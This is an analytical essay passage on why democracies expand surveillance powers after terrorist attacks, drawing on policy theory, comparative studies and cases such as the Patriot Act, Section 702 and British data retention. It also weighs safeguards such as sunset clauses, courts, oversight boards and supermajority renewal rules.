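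Officials may also overreact sincerely, because they often do not know how large a danger is. The signs of this are internal records of real alarm, measures much broader than the known plots, and a willingness to narrow those measures as better information arrives. Fear may explain why officials adopted a measure without explaining why they kept it long after the alarm had passed.

Finally, agencies may extend their powers by routine during quiet periods, and the law often follows the practice. For example, *Overcoming Liberal Democracy* (Boukalas, 2020) says that Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gave explicit legal authority for "equipment interference", or hacking, which the intelligence agencies were already doing and the government had tacitly acknowledged only in early 2015. An earlier British law on keeping communications data, passed within a week in July 2014, responded to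 a court ruling against the existing rules, not to an attack. Boukalas concludes that the 2016 Act legalised the agencies' working methods. This is largely right about hacking, although the Act also required a judge to approve the warrants.

Critics most often point to a poor fit between a surveillance power and the threat used to justify it. The Patriot Act, for example, extended wiretapping to computer fraud. A poor fit is a good reason to doubt a power but weak evidence of motive, because it could result from deceit, long-term planning, a minister's fear or an agency's carelessness.

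### Proposals that wait for a problem

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of prepared proposals in 1984. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that he rejected the idea that officials notice a problem, compare solutions and choose the best. He described three separate streams: problems that catch people's attention, proposals that specialists refine for years, and politics, which determines whether anyone in power wants to act. Major change requires all three to come together in a "window of opportunity", and most windows close before anyone uses them.

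Public attention can move on in weeks, while a workable proposal may take years to develop. This is why, as Kingdon found, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Roving wiretaps, which Congress refused in 1996 and granted in 2001, fit this pattern, because the politics had changed much more than the proposal. Ordinary disagreement can block such proposals even where a government has a majority. König and Finke (2015) found in *Legislative Governance in Times of International Terrorism* that conflict between Germany's coalition parties and between its two chambers made counter-terrorism laws less likely when the threat was low.

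Birkland (2004), in *The World Changed Today*, applied this approach to the September 2001 attacks and found that the resulting policies drew largely on existing ideas. Wong's estimate that the Senate had already passed nearly half of its first package may be too high, since the speech he cites mentions only "some of the provisions". Birkland found more innovation in cockpit security, which also closely matched the threat, since the hijackers had taken over cockpits.

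Kingdon's account makes preparation look less sinister. Health officials also draft plans before an epidemic, and a bill that specialists have argued over for years may be better than one written in a week. But sponsors may present an old proposal as the answer to a new event, and legislators may not ask whether it would have prevented that event. The theory is also so flexible that almost any law can be made to fit it afterwards. Dated drafts and private letters are therefore better evidence than the fact that a law followed an attack.

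### Why powers outlast a crisis

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economic historian Robert Higgs argued that government grows sharply in wars and depressions and then shrinks, but not to its earlier size. He called this the ratchet effect. Suppose a government spends 20 per cent of national income before a war, 45 per cent during it and 25 per cent afterwards. Most of the increase has been reversed, but the next crisis starts from a higher level of spending.

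In an encyclopedia entry for Econlib, an economics website, Higgs distinguished a government's size from its scope and power. The Social Security Act of 1935 gave the federal government new powers two decades before it had a major effect on spending. Scope and power measure surveillance better than size does. French agencies, for example, never used their power to run algorithms on web addresses, so a budget would not have revealed it.

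The economist Tyler Cowen objected that Sweden's government also grew, although Sweden stayed out of both world wars. A reader in the discussion at Econlib (2014) replied that the Swedish figures are ambiguous, because the trend depends on the starting date. Cowen's objection seriously challenges Higgs's account of government spending, but it matters less for surveillance, where one can often trace a power to a specific statute or order.

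A month after Bush signed the Patriot Act, Hanke and Higgs (2001) wrote in *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet* that "opportunists" were exploiting the crisis for their own ends. But temporary measures can outlast a crisis even without opportunists because, as Econlib (2006) pointed out, keeping them may simply be easier than ending them.

Blame makes that path easier still. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Suppose a surveillance power costs the public $50 million a year in money and lost privacy, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of preventing an attack that would do $10 billion of harm. Its expected benefit is:

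$10 billion × 0.001 = $10 million a year

A government that weighed all the costs and benefits would refuse the power. But the official who decides bears almost none of the $50 million cost, which is spread in small amounts across people who mostly do not know they are under surveillance. If an attack followed a refusal, the official might lose their job. The government can therefore keep too much surveillance even when each official acts sensibly, without lying or panicking.

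Voters sometimes punish governments that overreach. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020), a study of 79 countries, found that governments declare emergencies less often in election years, presumably because they expect voters to disapprove. But people are much less likely to notice an agency copying phone records than a state of emergency.

### Whether attacks lead to new laws

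Terrorism seems to reduce people's freedom somewhat. Hunter (2016), in *Terrorism, Civil Liberties, and Political Rights*, examined 48 democracies between 1971 and 2007 and found that attacks weakened both civil liberties and political rights, though more in some types of democracy than in others. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more attacks made a state of emergency more likely, and that repression generally rose substantially after a government declared one.

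Attacks at home are a poorer guide to which countries pass new counter-terrorism laws. Shor (2017), in *Why do They Legislate?*, studied 145 countries from 1970 to 2011 and found the most support for the explanation that laws spread between countries close in geography or culture. Pokalova (2015), in *Legislative Responses to Terrorism*, found that, before 2001, new laws were associated with the number of terrorist organisations in a country. Afterwards, the best predictors were whether the country already had counter-terrorism laws and whether it had joined the American "War on Terror".

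Outside pressure partly explains why governments passed counterterrorism laws after attacks on other countries. On 28 September 2001 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which required every member state to act against terrorist groups, and *Constructing a Global Counterterrorist Legislation Database* describes how the United States pressed its allies to legislate. Governments may also compete. In *European integration and the race to the top in counterterrorist regulations*, Epifanio and Thomas Plümper argue that a country with weaker measures than its neighbours fears becoming the easier target. These pressures do not make the laws pretexts, since a government can reasonably learn from an attack on another country.

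*Much Ado about Nothing?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that attacks themselves drive what governments do. But it compares the effects of attacks with those of counter-terrorism laws and constitutional limits, which seemed to matter little. The finding about laws is less likely to hold for surveillance, because agencies often need a statute to compel companies to cooperate.

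In *Freedom and Order*, Rubin (2011) compared the United States, Britain and Israel and found that neither the nature of an attack nor the number of deaths predicts the legal response. Rubin argues that presidents and prime ministers largely determine the response by presenting the attack as war or as crime, within limits set by public opinion and the legislature. Rubin cites Bill Clinton, who told Americans to wait for the evidence after TWA Flight 800 exploded. But the Clinton White House soon asked Congress for roving wiretaps, so officials who use calm language can still seek new powers.

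Rubin also describes Britain's response to the London bombings of July 2005 as limited, because members of Tony Blair's own party helped block his plan to hold suspects for 90 days without charge. Bolleyer (2019), in *Have changes in counterterrorism legislation before and after 9/11 curtailed civil rights?*, found that British restrictions increased considerably after the bombings. Both descriptions are partly true, since Parliament rejected the 90-day limit but doubled the existing one to 28 days.

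Bolleyer's project counted changes to counter-terrorism law in Britain, Ireland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand between 1980 and 2013. It found 431 that restricted rights and 134 that relaxed restrictions. Net of relaxations, each country added an average of 1.25 restrictions a year up to 2000 and 2.55 a year after the 2001 attacks. Surveillance had more restrictive changes than any other area, but its trend towards restriction was weaker after the attacks than before them. The surveillance trend fits slow, routine growth better than a sudden reaction.

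Outright repeal seems rare. Braml (2021), in *Anti-Terrorism Laws and Powers*, listed the main laws that G20 members had passed since the attacks and marked only one with a plain "no" under "retained", India's Prevention of Terrorism Act of 2002. Germany extended its temporary laws several times and removed their time limit in 2020. Braml's list somewhat overstates how rare repeal is, because it counts as retained both Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005, which Parliament repealed in 2011, and the Patriot Act, although Section 215 had lapsed.

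Braml also says that political leaders exaggerated terrorism by presenting it as a threat to the state's existence. An inventory of laws cannot show that they exaggerated, let alone that they knew they were doing so. The other studies do not measure intent either, so the records of individual cases are better evidence of it.

### The eight cases compared

Where two explanations apply to the same power, the table gives them in the order in which they mattered.

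| Case | Explanation that fits best | Main evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act and bulk phone records | Prepared proposal for the Act; overreaction, then routine, for the phone records | Congress had refused several of the powers in 1996; the phone programme lasted for years with little to show for it | It is strong for the Act, whose earlier versions are public, and moderate for the phone programme, which began in secret. |
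| Section 702 | Overreaction, then routine | The secret programme began within weeks of the attacks; the 2008 law went well beyond terrorism | It is moderate, because investigators saw classified files but could not question some of the main officials. |
| Encryption | Prepared proposal | Officials have sought guaranteed access since 1993; Robert Litt's email discussed how an attack might change the politics | It is strong on preparation and weak on any intent to mislead. |
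| French algorithms and cameras | Prepared proposal for the cameras; overreaction or preparation, then routine, for the algorithms | The camera clause predates the crowd trouble that officials cited for it; the algorithms' trial kept being extended | It is strong for the cameras and moderate for the algorithms, whose results are mostly secret. |
| Official warnings about AI | None established | The American orders of 2026 contain no published power to collect data on people, though one removed limits on using it | It is weak, because part of the policy is classified. |
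| Monitoring of chips, computing customers and developers | Prepared proposal for customer identity checks; otherwise precaution under uncertainty | The identity checks began as a measure against hackers; advocates of other measures published their reasoning | It is moderate for the identity checks and weak for the rest, because few proposals took effect. |
| Canada | Prepared proposal for Bill C-22; response to the shooting for the chatbot rules | Much of C-22 comes from a 2025 bill; C-34 covers chatbots, as researchers urged after the shooting | It is strong on timing, but nothing public shows that ministers used the shooting to pass C-22. |
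| Opponents of AI in the United States | Routine | Analysts applied existing powers to a new category of extremist | It is moderate, because the leaked documents show what analysts wrote but seldom who asked for it. |

In no row of the table is the best explanation that officials knowingly made false claims, though they sometimes came close to doing so. Officials who said that NSA programmes had stopped 54 attacks may not have read the agencies' more cautious list, which would be careless but not dishonest. The FBI's inflated count of locked phones also looks like an error.

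The clearest false statement concerned the surveillance itself. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and added, "Not wittingly." The agency was collecting most Americans' phone records, and Wyden's office had sent the question in advance. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, Clapper first called this the "least untruthful" answer he could give in public, then apologised for it as "clearly erroneous" and said he had not been thinking of the phone programme. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Even if he lied knowingly, he was concealing a surveillance power rather than inventing a threat.

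### Where secrecy hides the motive

The inspectors general who reviewed Stellar Wind, the secret programme that preceded Section 702, asked to interview George Tenet, John Ashcroft, David Addington, John Yoo and White House chief of staff Andrew Card, but all five declined. They were among the people best placed to explain why the White House used a presidential order instead of asking Congress to amend the surveillance law.

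Alberto Gonzales, by then attorney general, gave a partial answer in December 2005, when he said that members of Congress had advised the administration that an amendment would be "difficult, if not impossible". Two days later he said the difficulty was passing one without compromising the programme. His first statement suggests that officials didn't seek an amendment because they expected Congress to refuse, while the second suggests that they mainly wanted secrecy. Congress amended the same law in several ways through the Patriot Act in October 2001, so a refusal that autumn was far from certain. Without records of the internal discussions, outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more.

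Other records are missing because they were never written or are secret. The judge who approved the bulk collection of phone records in 2006 wrote no opinion, NSPM-11 has a classified annex, and France does not publish the search criteria its algorithms use. A government with an excellent case for surveillance would also hide the details from its targets, so secrecy is not evidence of bad faith. Classified files can also help officials, as they did when an inspector general reviewed the later threat memos.

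### The argument that governments balance well

Posner and Vermeule (2007), law professors at Chicago and Harvard, argue in *Terror in the Balance* that governments manage emergencies about as well as they manage anything else. They imagine a frontier of the best available combinations of security and liberty, along which more of one always means less of the other. In their view, a rational government moves towards security when danger rises and back towards liberty when it falls. Judges know less about the danger than the government does, so they should almost always defer to it.

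In excerpts published in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), they reply to critics that fear can improve decisions by overcoming inertia, and that judges panic too. They also reject the ratchet theory because its supporters usually cannot explain what keeps a policy in place, and they find "no evidence for ratchets in the history of American security policy". Aziz Huq, a critic writing for the Brennan Center, called their arguments on these points cogent.

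Some of the record supports them. Congress closed Total Information Awareness and let Section 215 lapse, and Bolleyer's 134 relaxations show that governments sometimes loosen such measures. Shor, Baccini and colleagues (2017) found that counter-terrorism laws harmed civil liberties more in moderately repressive states than in states with little repression. The American surveillance court approved the bulk collection of phone records for years, which partly supports their doubts about judges.

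The phone records programme is the hardest case for the theory. The government gave up a great deal of privacy for almost no security, so it was nowhere near the frontier and could have preserved more liberty with little loss of security. Posner and Vermeule could fairly answer that nobody knew this in October 2001, but that is a poor excuse for keeping the programme until 2015. A government can balance security against liberty only if it measures both, and the memos that renewed Stellar Wind did not routinely include an assessment of what the surveillance had achieved.

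Blame also provides the mechanism they say is missing. The rational government in their argument tries to maximise the welfare of the whole country, but an official who will be blamed for an attack and not for excess surveillance has a different incentive. Rubin adds that an emergency may call for fast police or military action but seldom for permanent legislation. Congress took a year to pass its main counter-terrorism law after the Oklahoma City bombing, and he sees no sign that the delay harmed security.

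Their argument concerns emergency decisions, so it also doesn't cover much of the table. Officials have sought access to encrypted messages for more than thirty years, and Canadian police wanted lawful access powers for more than two decades. In both cases legislators had time to ask for evidence, so urgency gave them little reason to defer.

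## Which safeguards limited the expansions

A legislature that grants a surveillance power can set an expiry date, require a judge's approval, create a body to inspect how agencies use the power, or control its funding. Other limits come from outside the legislature, when employees or journalists disclose a secret programme or a company refuses to cooperate. Each safeguard worked in at least one of the cases above and failed in another.

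| Safeguard | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | Section 215 lapsed in 2020 and Section 702 in 2026 | France made its intelligence algorithms permanent in 2021 |
| Courts | France's Constitutional Council struck down the algorithms' use of web addresses | The US surveillance court approved bulk phone records for seven years before any judge wrote an opinion justifying it |
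| Oversight bodies | An American board showed that the phone records had not uncovered a plot | Inspectors general could not question key officials behind Stellar Wind |
| Control of budgets | Congress ended the funding of Total Information Awareness | Two of its main components moved to the NSA under new names |
| Disclosure | Edward Snowden's documents led to the end of bulk phone records | After the press revealed warrantless wiretapping in 2005, Congress authorised a broader version |
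| Refusal by companies | Apple never wrote the software to open the San Bernardino iPhone | Anthropic lost its defence work, and the Pentagon used other suppliers |

### What happens when a power expires

The case for expiry dates, or sunset clauses, is that a power's supporters have to act to keep it. In *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, Lauenroth (2025) points out that a permanent power continues unless Congress repeals it, and that a president who wants to keep it can veto the repeal. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A temporary power ends unless both chambers vote to keep it, so a bare majority in either one can block renewal. This gives the administration a reason to explain what the power has achieved.

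Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that sunset clauses tend to entrench the mistakes they are meant to correct. Legislators who doubt a measure accept it because it is temporary, and later legislators renew it without much review.

Australia's experience supports Berman's argument. In 2003 its Parliament let the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, obtain warrants to question people not suspected of any crime and detain them for up to seven days. The opposition agreed only because the powers would expire after three years. *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016) calls this sunset clause the "spoonful of sugar" that made the law acceptable. When the three years ended, a parliamentary committee recommended renewing the powers for five years, but Parliament renewed them for ten.

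In 2012 Bret Walker, the independent monitor of Australia's security laws, found the questioning power useful but said that nobody had shown him a scenario, "hypothetical or real", that required detention. Two years later Parliament extended the questioning and detention powers again, citing the conflict in Iraq and Syria, and ordered a new review by Walker's successor. By 2016 ASIO had never asked to detain anyone. Parliament repealed the detention power in 2020, but the same law expanded compulsory questioning to cover espionage and foreign interference.

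Ordinary committee scrutiny limited the powers more than the expiry date did. The original 2002 bill would have applied to children as young as ten and allowed detention without a fixed limit, but committees removed both provisions before it passed.

Renewal debates can also draw very few legislators. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* reports that four members of the House of Lords, including the minister, spoke in 2003 on whether Britain should keep detaining foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. In 2006, only 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts. The indefinite detention power ended after Britain's highest court ruled against it in December 2004, not because Parliament declined to renew it.

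There is no good general figure for how often such laws end in renewal. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, noted that empirical studies were scarce. The best available evidence is therefore a small set of controversial powers:

| Temporary power | What happened at its deadlines |
|---|---|
| Sixteen sections of the Patriot Act | Congress made fourteen permanent and renewed two |
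| Section 215, one of those two | Renewed several times, narrowed in 2015, lapsed in 2020 |
| Section 702 | Renewed in 2012, 2018, 2023 and 2024, lapsed in 2026 after short extensions |
| French intelligence algorithms | Extended twice, then made permanent |
| French Olympic cameras | Lapsed in 2025, returned in a general law in 2026 |
| British data retention law of 2014 | Replaced by a permanent and wider law in 2016 |
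| Australian questioning and detention | Renewed repeatedly; detention repealed in 2020, questioning widened |

None of these powers ended permanently at its first deadline, and Sections 215 and 702 each lasted about eighteen years. The list probably makes renewal look more common than it is, because it leaves out laws that expired quietly. However, the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 13, 2021–22* reports that another group of Australian powers, including police stop and search, was extended in 2014 and 2018, and that the government proposed a further extension in 2021.

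Berman is therefore right about early deadlines, which tend to arrive while legislators still fear blame for the next attack. But later deadlines gave critics leverage. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015 and wrote stricter FBI rules into law in 2024 because the existing law was about to expire. Frequent deadlines are more useful than a single one, and a ten-year renewal like Australia's loses most of that advantage.

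### Britain's courts and data retention

Communications companies delete many of their records once they no longer need them for billing. A 2006 EU directive required governments to make companies keep metadata for between six months and two years, so that police could ask for it later. Britain's own rules depended on this directive. On 8 April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down as a disproportionate intrusion on privacy.

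British ministers waited three months before telling Parliament that the matter was an emergency. They introduced the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill on 10 July, and it became law a week later. It let the home secretary order companies to keep metadata for up to a year, and it was due to expire at the end of 2016. There was a real risk of losing evidence, since companies might have started deleting records, but the government's delay caused most of the rush.

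Two MPs, the Conservative David Davis and Labour's Tom Watson, challenged the law. In July 2015 the High Court ruled that it breached EU law because officials could use the retained metadata for purposes other than fighting serious crime, and without approval from a court or other independent body. The government appealed. On 21 December 2016 the EU court held that governments may not require the general and indiscriminate retention of everyone's metadata. By then Parliament had already passed a replacement for the law, which was due to expire ten days later.

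That replacement, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, kept the one-year limit and required a judge to approve each retention order. It also let the government demand "internet connection records", which list the sites and services a device has contacted. Boukalas notes that no other Western country classified these as communications data, the category with the weakest controls. More than 60 public authorities, including the Welsh Ambulance Service, could obtain communications data directly, usually with approval from one of their own officials.

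The campaign group Liberty challenged the new Act, and in April 2018 the High Court found the same two defects in its rules on access. This time the government changed the practice, creating an independent office to approve most requests and limiting the more revealing ones to serious crime. However, the definition of serious crime was broad, because it included any offence that involves sending a communication.

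According to Boukalas, the head of MI5 protested that the volume of requests, over 500,000 a year, would make any regulation unworkable. But the new office has been deciding most police requests since 2019, with exceptions for emergencies and national security.

A separate case, *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, concerned the bulk interception of messages on international cables. Campaigners and journalists brought it after Snowden's disclosures in 2013, and the European Court of Human Rights gave its final judgment in May 2021. The court accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk but found three faults in Britain's system. A minister, rather than someone independent of the government, approved the warrants, the applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and search terms linked to a particular person needed no prior approval. The rules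 also failed to protect journalists' confidential material.

The judgment was about a law that the 2016 Act had already replaced, and the Act required judges to approve bulk warrants. The judgment's clearest practical result was the independent approval that the government introduced in 2023 for searches aimed at journalists' confidential material. But a year later Parliament relaxed the rules on large datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy, and let agencies search internet connection records to find suspects they had not yet identified.

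Nearly a decade of litigation changed who approves access and for what reasons, but not how much data companies and agencies may collect. Independent approval was still a real gain, and the courts imposed it over the agencies' objections. The timing favoured the government throughout, because each judgment came after the power had been in use for years and set out for ministers exactly what a lawful version would need.

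### An oversight board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) showed that the American phone records programme achieved almost nothing, which no court could have done. Members of Congress (2025) told an appeals court that their oversight depends on the board and cited its report on Section 215 as instrumental. The board has five seats, of which one party may hold no more than three, and it needs three members for a quorum.

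In January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The third, Sharon Bradford Franklin, did not, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). In May, Judge Reggie Walton, who had rebuked the NSA over its phone records in 2009, ruled the dismissals unlawful. He wrote that if a president could fire members at will, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (Newsday).

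On 1 July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that ruling. It later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that Congress could not stop a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

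That decision left LeBlanc and Felten in a difficult position, because the commission's members lost an explicit legal protection against removal, while the oversight board's statute does not mention removal. Their best remaining argument is that the board only investigates and advises. It cannot fine anyone or stop a programme, so its members arguably hold no executive power for a president to control. Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged that some offices lack such power, but according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve.

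The case was still undecided on 13 November, when James (2026) argued in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the judges should side with the board's members. Four days later, an appeals panel was weighing how *Slaughter* applies to two small government boards, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026).

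The board can still publish staff reports under rules it adopted in October 2024, before the dismissals. According to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, it also still has a role in checking the privacy safeguards for personal data that companies transfer from Europe to the United States. LeBlanc told Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* that Williams can make statements only in her own name and cannot issue a board report.

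The first major test was PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which staff published in April, shortly before the law was due to expire. It called the programme valuable and warned that a drop in FBI searches for Americans might mean agents were missing threats. On the same day, the intelligence agencies disclosed that those searches had risen by about a third in 2025, from 5,518 to 7,413. A lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the report a "BethCLOB report", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

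The report may well be right about the programme's value, which all five members accepted in 2023. But the 2023 majority also wanted a court to approve searches for Americans, and in 2026 no remaining member held that view. The board's earlier reports included the members' disagreements, so readers could see which findings were contested.

The board had also fallen to a single part-time member in 2017, as The Intercept described in *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). It did not regain a quorum until late 2018. A president can therefore weaken the board by leaving seats empty, without dismissing anyone.

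### Leaks, budgets and refusals

Courts often depend on leaks to review secret surveillance. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages, as such proof was secret. Four months later Snowden disclosed an order requiring a Verizon company to hand over its customers' call records. The ACLU was one of those customers, so it could show that the programme affected it. In 2015 it won the appeals court ruling against bulk collection.

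Disclosure is still an unreliable safeguard. It requires someone to risk prison, and that person may also reveal legitimate operations against foreign targets, as Snowden did. Editors may delay publication, as the *New York Times* did when it held its 2005 article on warrantless wiretapping for more than a year after the White House asked it not to publish. Once a programme is public, the government can ask the legislature to approve it, as happened with Section 702 and hacking by British agencies.

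Congress has seldom used its control of spending against an existing surveillance programme. In July 2013, seven weeks after Snowden's first disclosure, the House voted 217 to 205 against defunding the bulk collection of phone records. The next year it voted 293 to 123 to bar spending on warrantless searches for Americans in Section 702 data, but negotiators dropped the ban from the final law. Surveillance is also cheap. The phone records programme that replaced bulk collection cost about $33 million a year, less than a thousandth of what American intelligence agencies spend, so pressure to save money would not have ended it.

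A company's refusal protects only its own customers, and only while the company can afford to refuse. *USA Today* reported in 2006 that, after the 2001 attacks, the regional phone company Qwest declined to give the NSA its call records without a court order, but its larger rivals supplied theirs. Apple could resist the FBI because strong security helps sell phones, but it responded to Britain's secret order by withdrawing a security feature there.

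### A larger majority at each renewal

The Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a much stronger kind of expiry date in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). Ackerman thought that terrorism seldom threatens a state's survival but does cause panic, and that governments need a way to reassure people without restricting their freedom permanently. Under his plan, a state of emergency would need growing support to continue:

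- The government could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not sitting.
- A simple majority could then approve two or three months.
- The next two months would need 60 per cent, and the two after that 70 per cent.
- Every later extension of two months would need 80 per cent.

Under Ackerman's proposal, an emergency would need 80 per cent support to continue after about seven months. He expected this to make governments more careful from the start, since they would soon need their opponents' votes. Opposition parties would hold most seats on the oversight committees, which would have immediate access to all documents. After the emergency ended, an inquiry led by the opposition would publish a report within a year.

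Ackerman was thinking mainly of detention without the usual evidence, but the votes on Section 702 give a rough idea of how his rule might work for surveillance:

| Vote | House in favour | Senate in favour | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, original law | 293 to 129 (69%) | 69 to 28 (71%) | 50% |
| 2012 renewal | 301 to 118 (72%) | 73 to 23 (76%) | 60% |
| 2018 renewal | 256 to 164 (61%) | 65 to 34 (66%) | 70% |
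| 2024 renewal | 273 to 147 (65%) | 60 to 34 (64%) | 80% |

With one step for each renewal, the law would have failed in 2018, though its supporters would probably have offered a concession to win more votes, perhaps the warrant requirement that failed on a tied vote in 2024. The rule would not have stopped the Patriot Act in October 2001, when it won 84 per cent of the House and 99 per cent of the Senate, but it makes a law passed in panic hard to renew.

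Critics attacked Ackerman's proposal from opposite directions. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, were wary of any talk of setting the ordinary constitution aside in an emergency. Adrian Vermeule, who co-wrote *Terror in the Balance*, titled his reply *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2011). Ackerman conceded that officials might use a new emergency procedure for "middling crises" simply because it existed. The plan also seems to undermine itself, because a legislature too frightened to refuse a power is unlikely to bind itself to a strict rule for renewing it. In the United States, a later Congress could also repeal an ordinary statute by simple majority. Legislators would have to adopt the rule in a calm period, when few of them see a need for it.

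The rule also suits emergencies better than permanent intelligence work. Foreign espionage does not end after seven months, and a minority could use its veto to extract unrelated concessions. It would be better to require a growing majority only for the parts of a power that affect people under no suspicion, such as searches for Americans or the retention of everyone's metadata. A simple majority could still renew the collection of foreign targets' messages.

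### Evaluation that legislators have to answer

*Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) connects expiry dates with formal reviews of how a law has worked, which matters because either one is weak alone. Australia had both on paper, but Parliament still renewed the detention power before the next review had begun. France's evaluators reported on the Olympic cameras but had no required standard to judge the software against.

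A legislature could close these gaps in the original law by stating what the power must achieve, requiring the evaluator to report several months before the deadline, and letting the power expire if no report appeared. It could also require itself to vote on each recommendation separately, so that there would at least be a public record of any finding it ignored. Blackbourn and McGarrity show why a government should not be able to order a second review when it dislikes the first, since overlapping inquiries let politicians choose the answer they prefer.

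The evaluator's position also needs protection. After *Slaughter*, an American evaluator would be safer working for Congress than inside the executive branch. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, already works for Congress, and only Congress can remove its head, who serves a fifteen-year term. Intelligence agencies have often resisted the office's requests for information, so the law would have to guarantee access.

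Publishing results also helps people outside the government. Yearly counts showed how far FBI searches for Americans had fallen after 2021. But these counts don't measure the searches' value, and agencies could also publish how many searches produced new information, how many led to an arrest or a warning, and how many broke the rules. Secrecy justifies a shorter delay than officials tend to claim. Ackerman observed that news of a particular operation can help terrorists for a few days and is usually worthless to them a week later, while some methods stay sensitive for much longer. A law could therefore require agencies to publish totals promptly and a fuller account after a few years.

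### Would stronger rules slow the response to a real threat?

Officials object that evaluations and large majorities can take too long to secure when there is a threat. The objection is strongest where a rule applies to each search. An agent who has to justify every search may decide not to run one, a danger the oversight board's staff described in April 2026. Nobody can count the plots missed for this reason. A lapse in the law can also do harm even if existing orders remain valid, as in 2008, when some companies became less willing to cooperate.

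Emergency exceptions answer much of the objection that prior approval is too slow. Ackerman would let a government act first and seek approval within two weeks. *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a similar point about the emergency exception in the proposed warrant rule for Section 702. Such exceptions need a check afterwards, or agencies will use them routinely. The British office that approves requests for communications data is useful evidence that prior approval can work, because it does at large scale what MI5's head had called unworkable.

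Evaluation and publication take staff time and may embarrass officials, but they barely affect an agency's speed because they happen months or years after it starts using a power. Requiring a growing majority for renewal carries a greater risk, because a stubborn minority could end a useful programme while the threat continued. Legislators could reduce that risk by giving agencies a fixed period, perhaps six months, to wind the programme down without adding new targets. Section 702 already has a similar nine-month transition, but it lets agencies carry on almost as before.
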